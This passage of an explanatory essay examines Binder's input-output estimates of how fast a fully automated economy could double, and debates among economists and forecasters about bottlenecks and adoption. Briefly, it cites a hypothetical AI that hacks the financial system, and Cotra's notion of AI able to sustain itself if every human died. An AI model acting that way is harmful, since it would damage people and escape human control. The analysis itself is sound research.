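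g = 1 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.71 per year,

and the stock of machines doubles in 0.693 / 0.71, or about 0.97 years. The machine maker alone would seem to double in 0.69 years, so leaving out the steel mill makes growth look 40 percent faster than it is. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the rate would fall to 0.61.

The economy grows this fast only with the right mix of industries. Out of every 100 machines, 71 must make machines and 29 must make steel. If 50 start out making steel, the other 50 make only 50 new machines in the first year, while the steel mill could make two and a half times as much steel as is needed.

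The full calculation works the same way, with tables of numbers in place of the single figures. Table A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, B the stock of buildings and equipment it needs per dollar of yearly output, and D the part of that stock it has to replace each year. If x is the list of outputs and all of them grow at the rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Industries use up what they produce, replace worn-out equipment with it, or add it to the stock. A standard theorem implies that there is a highest growth rate and that only one mix of industries sustains it.

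### The American economy without workers

The Census Bureau surveys businesses only every five years, and compiling the tables takes years more, so the latest detailed tables cover 2017. They distinguish 402 industries, and the calculation uses the 398 whose products are also tracked separately. Private buildings and equipment come to about $27 trillion. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which brings the total to $34 trillion.

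He then replaces the workers with machines. If the machines cost nothing, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. In a more realistic version, every industry has to own robots and pay for computing. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, so an industry needs roughly 10 cents' worth of robots for each dollar of yearly wages it used to pay for physical work. A server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers, which adds about 5 cents per dollar of wages.

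The result also depends on how many hours the factories run. The table shows how long it would take for both output and the stock of machines to double.

| How intensively factories run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
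| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.8 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of every week | 0.5 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

An automated economy would probably fall between the last two rows, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but cutting tools would still wear out.

In his article for a general audience, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not change the growth rate significantly, but his table shows it adding 70 to 80 percent to the doubling time. The economy would still grow very fast, doubling in one and a half to two years instead of about one.

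A tenfold test also covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. The central figure comes from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times the central amount, a server would replace only 1.3 workers, and an industry would have to invest nearly five years' wages in computers for each job it automated. In a discussion of the series, Binder accepted that a thousandfold higher cost could greatly slow growth, but he expected the cost to fall quickly. AI that expensive would also not be AGI as he defines it, because it would cost more than the workers it replaced.

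In the economy that grows fastest, construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics make up 62 percent of output, compared with about 10 percent today. Machinery alone rises from 1.1 percent to 17 percent. Most output comes from ordinary heavy industry, while robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent.

As a check, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 wealthy countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, doubling times range from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany. It seems unlikely that French industry could double almost twice as fast as German industry. Differences in how statisticians value old buildings and machines may explain much of the gap, which suggests that any single country's figure could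 be wrong by several months or more. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

### Waiting for factories to open

So far the calculation has assumed that new factories start work at once. A construction lag of τ years slows growth here just as it did in the payback calculations. For a single industry, the actual growth rate r satisfies

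r = g·e^(−rτ).

With g = 1 and a lag of one year, r is 0.57, and doubling takes 1.2 years instead of 0.7. A lag reduces growth more when growth is fast. With the same lag, raising g from 1 to 2 increases r only to 0.85, and raising it to 4 increases r only to 1.2. Once an economy doubles in about the time it takes to build a factory, it gains more from building faster than from making its machines more productive.

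*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month lag allows for about a year of construction, which is a fairly ordinary schedule. The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If they use them at a steady pace over a year, the average wait is six months.

In the summary of his interview with Binder, Moorhouse says that roughly annual doubling would hold even under heavy regulation. The series largely supports this if regulation only slows construction. With an average lag of two years for buildings, which corresponds to about four years of construction, a fully reinvesting economy that ran its factories day and night would still double in about 17 months. The calculation cannot represent a government that refuses permission to build altogether.

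### How much people keep for themselves

The maximum growth rate assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, whereas Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which implies about ten months at full reinvestment because growth would be twice as fast. In the first part of the series, factories that run day and night with stops for maintenance come close to a ten-month doubling time only if new ones open without delay. With construction lags and costlier raw materials, they would double in about 14 months at full reinvestment and 28 months at half. Even with those corrections, factories that ran every hour of the week would double in about nine months at full reinvestment.

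Economists often model this choice with the formula (g − ρ) / η, which gives the growth rate that serves people best over time. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If g is 0.59, ρ is 0.1 and η is 1.5, growth is about 0.33 a year and the economy doubles in roughly two years. People who feared a catastrophe would discount the future more and invest less.

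The next table adds these corrections one at a time. Each row includes the ones above it.

| Added to the model | Doubling time, day and night with stops | Doubling time, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy that need twice the equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction lags | 14 months | 9 months |
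| Consumption, by the economists' formula | 26 months | 15 months |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference in both columns, and production data don't show how much people would consume. Binder thinks competition would keep investment high. If two equal countries had a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

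A reader of the series asked who would want a new car every other day. Others answered that factories can expand to make more factories without waiting for consumers, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The first reader replied that these were special cases. This seems right for peacetime, when robot owners would presumably expand production only as far as they expected people to use the output. But giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support at least three doublings before it became a serious limit.

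### Starting from today's economy

The present economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery, to grow at the maximum rate. The second part of the series estimates how long the change would take, beginning with a simple model. Investors put a share s of national output Y into an automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital after t years is

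K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the original economy. This takes ln(1 + gκ/s) / g years, where κ is the capital an economy needs, measured in years of output, and s is the share of output that investors contribute. Suppose g is 0.6, κ is 3, and s is 13 percent, about the share the US now puts into structures, equipment and housing. Output then doubles in about four and a half years. If s is only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve and a half. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth delays the doubling by only eight years, because the automated sector soon produces most of its own new capital.

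Binder's main model follows 71 industries, since the calculation would be too slow with 398. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new equipment, without reducing anyone's present consumption. The best plan is to move quickly towards the fastest-growing mix of industries and then keep that mix as the economy grows. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they already make up a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand. Since industries double at different times, Binder uses utility output as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy.

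| Conditions | Utility output doubles after | Utility output quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run as they do now, no construction lag | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Factories run day and night, no construction lag | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| The same, with a six-month lag and half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| The same, with a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

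The third row is probably the most useful, because it allows for both delays and consumption. The number of robots rises much more steeply from its tiny base. If factories run day and night, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This growth is at first similar to Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years, but much slower than in *AI 2027*, where factories make robots at a rate of 12 million a year within about a year of superintelligence.

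The model also casts doubt on one reason that scenario gives for its fast start, that the new zones can buy and take apart existing equipment. When Binder lets the planner demolish buildings and reuse the components, utility output doubles at most a few months sooner. Most equipment is already making things that people need, and much of the rest of the nation's capital is housing. Car plants aren't spare capacity either, because vehicle manufacturing more than triples its share of output in the fastest-growing mix. A small zone could still gain a great deal by outbidding other buyers for machines, but such purchases can't make the whole economy grow.

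Binder expects such bidding to raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them while the boom lasted.

Unlike any real government or market, the planner knows every industry's needs years in advance, never misjudges an order, and has working robots for every job from the first day. American factories in 1942 hoarded materials and stopped for lack of parts, and a real expansion would probably have some of the same trouble, although AI could reduce it. But much of the economy may have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

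### Different ways of making things

The yearly doubling rests on the assumption that factories keep their 2017 methods, with robots replacing people. The third part of the series looks for methods that would allow faster growth without new inventions. Most of these would be worthwhile because labour would be cheap and saving time would be valuable.

The most convincing change is to stop paying for things that exist only because people work in industry, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With the shortest construction lags that companies have achieved, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year and cuts the doubling time from a year to nine and a half months.

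AI might also run ordinary plants more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only one-third of the spread in productivity between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. A third change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's later decades of service are worth almost nothing.

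Finally, industries could use more labour and less equipment, because robots and computing would cost only about 8 percent of the wages they replace. Together, the four changes give a rate of 1.28, or a doubling time of six and a half months.

Old input-output tables provide a partial check on the idea that production could use less equipment. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines. This made each worker more productive but required more equipment per ton of steel. He identifies 97 products comparable across the decades and uses a model to select the best production method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combining these methods with most of the other changes gives doubling times of four and a half to five months.

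Binder's central range for existing methods is four to eight months. The fast end depends on much weaker evidence than the yearly doubling does. For example, the limits on how far engineers could lighten each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Comparing a machine from 1987 with one from 2017 also requires guessing how much better the newer one is. The saving on offices is easier to accept, because a factory with no employees doesn't need them.

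### Metals, oil and electricity

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each ton of metal. Among the metals that industry uses in bulk, copper is the most serious case. The average copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times as large as today's would have to use 0.25 percent ore and need twice as much mining equipment per ton of copper. An economy ten times as large would have to use 0.15 percent ore and need 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is no longer in separate grains that a mill can pick out, and extraction would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

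Even so, costlier metals hardly affect the growth rate. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, it would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium, which is far more abundant, can replace copper in most wiring. Rarer metals are harder to judge. One reader calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though industry would use less of both as their prices rose.

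Oil is a larger problem, because an economy burns most of it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, but an economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. When a reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, Binder agreed that substitutes were plentiful and said the limit applied only to today's methods. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

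The series therefore models an economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity. The doubling times below assume full reinvestment, no construction lag and factories that run day and night.

| Source of electricity | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.9 years | – |
| Wind, no storage | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Solar, no storage | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
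| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Nuclear | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

The row for solar without storage is inconsistent with the assumption that factories run all night, so it mainly shows how expensive batteries are. Binder summarises the doubling times as "closer to two years than one" at today's costs.

A reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Four hours of storage adds about nine months to the doubling time at 2023 costs and six months at 2030 costs. If each additional four hours added the same amount, twelve hours would bring the doubling time to about 3.3 years at 2023 costs and 2.6 years at 2030 costs. This crude extrapolation suggests that "closer to two years" is optimistic for an economy that relies on present-day solar panels and batteries. Nuclear plants avoid this problem, but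 they take years to build, and the table leaves out construction lags.

Giving up fossil fuels would also cancel most of the gain from better methods. With offices and other human overheads removed and factories running day and night, the fourth part of the series estimates a maximum growth rate of 1.15, or a doubling time of seven months. Using solar power lowers the rate to 0.48, or a doubling time of 17 months. But free energy would raise the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because industries such as steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

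The very light solar panels in the fourth part, which could double in weeks, would remove the energy limit if engineers could make them work. Known reserves of the iodine and caesium they need would last until around 100 terawatts, two and a half doublings above current world power use of about 18 terawatts. Seawater contains far more iodine, and Binder thinks that designs without caesium should be possible.

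### Prices, averages and trade

Price changes affect the estimated growth rate less than one might expect. This matters because the method uses dollar figures from 2017, and an industrial explosion would change every price. Suppose the price of steel doubles in the two-industry example. The machine maker then spends twice as much on steel per machine, but the mill needs half as many machines per dollar of steel. The product of the two numbers is still 0.4, so the growth rate is still 0.71. The same cancellation happens in the full table.

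An input-output estimate works perfectly only if each industry makes one product. The machinery industry makes thousands, and companies in a fast-growing economy would buy a different mix from the one American companies bought in 2017. The tables also give equipment stocks for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so each detailed industry is assigned the average for its group. That average could hide the needs of a product that requires unusually expensive factories.

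One reader suggested that advanced computer chips were the most likely hidden bottleneck, because their supply chain is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chip-making accounts for little of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for a long lead time by starting more plants at once. He admitted that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry and that he had not studied it in detail. His answer is persuasive over several doublings but less so for the first, when the few companies that can build the most advanced chip-making machines would already have as many orders as they could fill.

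The model also treats the country as a closed economy. American factories buy imported chips, machine tools and minerals, and the calculation in effect assumes that the country could make them all at home with the equipment its own industries use. Similar results for other countries make this assumption more believable, because they suggest that an industrial bloc could supply itself at about the same speed. A single country that lost its imports would have to build the missing industries before it could grow at the calculated rate. Binder's transition model doesn't test the loss of imports, because it assumes that present trade continues throughout.

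### Why everything depends on automation

Economists might also object that rich countries grow through new ideas, which are getting harder to find. Binder answers that growth depends on new ideas only when the workforce can't be manufactured. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to run it, so most investment replaces what has worn out. If companies could build workers as well as factories, they could keep adding both without new ideas.

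The whole result depends on robots being able to do every job. Suppose the steel mill in the two-industry economy still needs human workers, and their number is fixed. Steel output then stays at, say, 10 units a year, which is enough for 20 machines. However many machines the machine maker owns, it can make only 20 a year. The stock of machines grows by the same number each year instead of the same percentage, so there is no maximum growth rate to calculate. The tests with expensive robots don't cover this case, because they assume that a robot can do every job at some price.

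The assumption requires full automation, but only of part of the economy. Robots would have to replace miners, electricians, repair crews and builders, but not doctors, lawyers or babysitters, whose work isn't an input to steel or machinery. Construction is almost a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix, and its work is irregular and varies from site to site. Binder's reasons for expecting robots to manage such work are the arguments about remote control and general intelligence, and the input-output tables provide no further evidence for it.

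This supports the remark, posted with a copy of Moorhouse's interview, that Binder's work shows what is possible but little about how likely it is. Someone who gives full automation of physical work a 10 percent chance by 2040 can accept every number in the series and still think an industrial explosion by then is improbable. But the series makes it hard to believe that robots will do all industrial work and growth will still stay near 3 percent. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected and factories run no harder than they do now, the calculated doubling time at full reinvestment is about two years. It would be twenty years or more only if people reinvested very little, governments forbade the expansion, or robots remained unable to do some essential job.

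## Bottlenecks in growth theory and in practice

Binder's yearly doubling requires robots that can do every job heavy industry depends on. Many economists expect machines to take over most tasks but be held back by the ones people still have to do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to such bottlenecks. Growth theory can show how much a few slow tasks would limit growth, but how long they would stay slow depends on regulators, managers and how capable robot hands become.

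### When machines can build machines

Economists usually describe production as a combination of labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). At present the two are complements, because an extra machine is worth little without somebody to run it. Long-run growth therefore depends on making workers more productive, which rich countries have done at about 2 percent a year.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens if machines can replace workers completely. In the simplest case, output is

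Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is what each worker produces. A is what each machine produces, or in effect how many machines one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of the output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of sA − d for as long as they keep reinvesting. If technology also raises A, growth accelerates, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would sharply raise growth even if people still did all the research.

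Scarce natural resources weaken this result less than one might expect. Land and other resources now earn less than 5 percent of income. If they kept a share of 5 percent, a thousandfold increase in machines would reduce the output of each machine by about 29 percent (1,000^−0.05 = 0.71). Without new technology, growth would eventually stop, but only after an expansion far larger than any in the published scenarios. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would be 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when machines can't replace workers. A resource that nothing could replace would be a more serious constraint, because its owners would take a growing share of income until output stopped rising.

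### Weak links

All of this assumes that machines can do every task. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which production requires many tasks and machines can do only some of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links" because they limit total output.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output in one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite however well machines do the others. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

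(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. Doing all cognitive work at no cost would raise output by about 18 percent. If tasks could substitute for one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.75, output would more than triple.

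They also simulate how growth might change as automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, as they have in American private business since 1950, and growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Income heads towards infinity before 2060. If a few essential tasks always need people, growth instead falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

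Even the slow version could end in fast growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between output, ideas and automation in a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at rate n, long-run growth is Φn / (1 − Φ). Φ is 0.95 for private business, so with population growth of 1 percent the economy would grow by 19 percent a year, but only in the very distant future. This result assumes that the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For computers Φ is about 2, which implies explosive growth.

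Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones assumes. It reports a growth rate of 13 percent for 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and therefore predicts at least 30 percent instead.

The simulations can't settle this. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what they measured, their minimum estimate of machines' yearly advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

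Their model also fixes investment at 20 percent of output, which rules out the heavy reinvestment that would drive an industrial explosion. Capital starts at 2.5 times annual output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. If full automation left output per unit of capital unchanged, reinvesting a fifth of output would make the capital stock grow by 3 percent a year. Reinvesting half would give 15 percent, and reinvesting everything would give 35 percent, or a doubling time of two years. The slow growth in the simulations therefore comes partly from slow automation and partly from low investment. It doesn't contradict Binder's figure for an economy that has already automated industry and reinvests most of what it makes.

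Weak links could also make AI dangerous before it makes anyone much richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging a single link can cause great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might do this by hacking the financial system, long before robots could run a mine.

### If one task in 20 still needs people

Binder replies that a few tasks robots can't do would matter less than they seem to, because the workers robots replaced could do them. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

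Suppose an economy has 20 tasks, each employing a twentieth of the workforce, and every product requires all 20 in fixed proportions. Robots learn to do 19 of them. If the displaced workers stay at home, output can't rise, because the same few people are still doing the last task. If they all move to the last task, output can rise 20-fold, because 20 times as many people are doing it.

σ is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. With a higher σ, extra robot work can partly make up for the scarce human work. The table shows the most that output could rise if robots did unlimited amounts of the other 19 tasks.

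| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Displaced workers stay at home | All workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | 20 times |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti's own value implies that Binder's 20-fold limit is too low. Their simulations also let workers move between tasks, so the two sides agree on this part of the theory but disagree about how soon robots will be able to do the other 19 tasks.

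But the 20-fold figure assumes that everyone is willing and able to move to the remaining task. If a third of the workforce stayed in jobs such as nursing and teaching, the limit with fixed proportions would be about 13-fold. The limit also depends on how many people the remaining task employs now. If it employs a fifth of the workforce, output can rise only fivefold even if everyone moves, which takes little more than two years at one doubling a year.

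Retraining could be a bigger problem. At one doubling a year, the last task would need 5 percent of the workforce at the start, 10 percent after one year, 20 after two, 40 after three and 80 after four. Two-fifths of all workers would have to learn the job in the fourth year alone. That might be possible for simple assembly work if an AI gave instructions through a headset. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that could need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building. If the last task were a skilled trade with a four-year apprenticeship, most of the workforce would have to start training immediately, with about 15 apprentices for every qualified worker.

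Binder expects people to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time those tasks limit production. Trammell and Korinek describe an incentive to do this. As the remaining workers become scarcer relative to machines, their wages rise, so even an expensive robot becomes worth building. But however high wages are, companies can't build a robot that nobody knows how to make. If output rose 20-fold in a little over four years and then stayed flat until robots could do the last task in year ten, growth over the decade would still average 35 percent a year.

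### Physical output and GDP

Economists and those who forecast an industrial explosion disagree partly because they measure different things. Trammell and Korinek discuss an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce what consumers want. The number of machines can then grow rapidly while consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods.

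Physical output could grow far more than GDP. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services that only people can provide. Factories then make 100 times as many goods, while services stay the same. Valued at the original prices, output has risen about 50-fold. But goods are now so cheap that they make up only a tiny part of spending. If σ is 0.3 and statisticians keep updating the prices they use, measured GDP rises by only about 35 percent. GDP would rise more if much of the new output were machinery for further expansion, because investors would keep buying it long after consumers had enough goods. Even so, a country could multiply its capacity to make drones without a similar rise in its GDP.

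The best-known low estimate, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, also starts from a different premise. He calculated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities, which newer systems have far surpassed. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Aghion and Simon Bunel made different empirical choices and found 0.7 points, or about 7 percent over ten years. Neither estimate covers an economy in which robots do all industrial work, so neither tests Binder's calculation.

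### How quickly would firms use it?

Robots that can do a job don't raise output until somebody puts them to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that putting any powerful technology to work takes a long time. Developers have to turn a capable model into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. That adaptation can be extremely slow. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of failing to modernise are enormous.

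In the conference slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI to transform society "over decades" and compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but much more after they reorganised the factory around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes could do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more ambitious tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because companies could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed.

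AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy a system. In a survey of legal professionals, AI use rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The project thinks AI spreads easily because people can consult it much as they would an assistant. Its scenarios depend mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it expects superintelligence to help them reduce bureaucracy.

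It also acknowledges that industry faces more barriers, because firms have to build robots and refit factories. This is a large concession for an industrial explosion, because it means the figures for doctors and lawyers are weak evidence about factories. A doctor can try a chatbot in a minute and ignore a bad answer, but a manufacturer that automates a production line has to spend a great deal before it knows whether the line works, and may be liable if a robot injures someone.

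Narayanan and Kapoor think the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. The project sees self-improving AI as the central disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so improving its design wouldn't remove them.

New firms might avoid some of these delays. Binder compares AGI to the arrival of skilled workers, who can join a business without the new roads and filling stations that cars needed. If one American state kept robots out, a neighbouring state could take the investment. But a reader who works on deploying AI, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubted that greater intelligence would solve problems of trust and liability, and noted that new companies have usually taken decades to displace old ones. Mowshowitz calls slow adoption the strongest criticism of Plan A, but thinks it would not remain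 a problem for long once AI was sufficiently advanced.

Some of these delays would slow a robot economy less than an ordinary economy adopting AI. Most of its factories would be new, so they would have no old routines to change, and the special zones in the scenarios would waive many of the rules. It could also begin with only one willing government. The electrification analogy is therefore a better guide to how long existing firms would take to change than to how fast a new industrial zone could grow.

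### Could AI sustain itself without people?

In a debate for Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee consider a much more demanding milestone, which Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI". She means AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

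Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly a lack of intelligence, so AI progress could make existing robot bodies far more useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Human bodies also heal and can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would be useless to most businesses, even if it did the job perfectly on the first day.

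Lee's doubts come partly from his reporting on simpler machines. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed its growth. He also recalls that ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99 percent of situations, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

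Much of what workers know is not in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because they would have lost the thousands of specialists who know how to keep particular machines running. Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Companies would train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and a more intelligent AI could learn unfamiliar work by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

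Lee questions how strong the profit motive is, because replacing the staff of a chip factory would save their wages but might not make the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the larger profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. The moderator, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained workers has made it hard to build chip factories in the United States. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But if the shortage is of expertise, robots that only take over routine work won't relieve it.

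Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a nearly automated economy would need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the remaining work is scattered around the world in mines, forests and crawl spaces, and on telephone poles.

Lee's path to automation would still allow a great deal of industrial growth. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of a typical job while a person does the rest. Production could then grow 20- to 100-fold before labour ran short. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a person needed at a mine for 1 percent of the day, or about 15 minutes, still has to be nearby and can't look after 99 other mines on different continents. Even so, someone could accept Lee's 50-year forecast for self-sufficiency and still expect industry to expand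 quickly much sooner.

Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds. Cotra would expect later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She also wants researchers to track how good robot hands are, how many humanoids companies make, and how many people the whole AI supply chain needs, from mines to power plants. She guesses that it now needs tens of millions, a number that should fall if her forecast is right. Lee would expect earlier dates if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and much more numerous, even if their hands were still poor. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential.

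The rapid growth in humanoid shipments during 2026 gives Lee some reason to reconsider, but shipment totals provide little evidence of how long a humanoid lasts in a factory or what it costs to maintain.

### Do the bottlenecks in Plan A "bite hard enough"?

When readers doubted that Plan A's physical build-out could happen so quickly, the AI Futures Project replied that the bottlenecks were real but "don't bite hard enough" to prevent it. Plan A models some of these bottlenecks, but the AI Futures Project gave no figures for them in its reply.

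Another reader did give figures on financing. The largest cloud companies invested $148 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue in May was running at $47 billion a year, or about $12 billion a quarter. This compares several companies' spending with one AI developer's revenue, so it can't show that the investment is unprofitable, but it does show how much AI revenue has to grow to pay for the build-out. If automation took several years longer than the project expects, investors might cut back before robots could do much.

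Binder's model provides a rough test of whether electricity would be a serious bottleneck. With a six-month construction lag and half of output reinvested, electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double for the first time, growing about 17 percent a year. In Plan A, GDP is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. For both to be true in the same year, the economy would have to use over a third less electricity per dollar of output than the year before. That might happen for a year or two if most of the growth came from software, but it would be hard to sustain while factories multiplied. Companies could ease the shortage by starting to build power plants before AGI arrived. In Binder's model, electricity slows growth in the first few years, but growth remains far above today's.

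The answer on robotics depends mostly on the premise that capable robots would soon follow automated AI research. Trammell and Korinek lend this some support, since they think automated research would bring fully capable machines sooner. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if software matched the human brain's efficiency. That capacity has doubled about every ten months.

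But Trammell and Korinek also warn that research may depend on information from real production. Millions of virtual researchers could then be short of data until robots had worked in enough factories. Adding researchers would help automate a job such as folding sheet metal only if they could learn the work from simulations and a limited number of trials.

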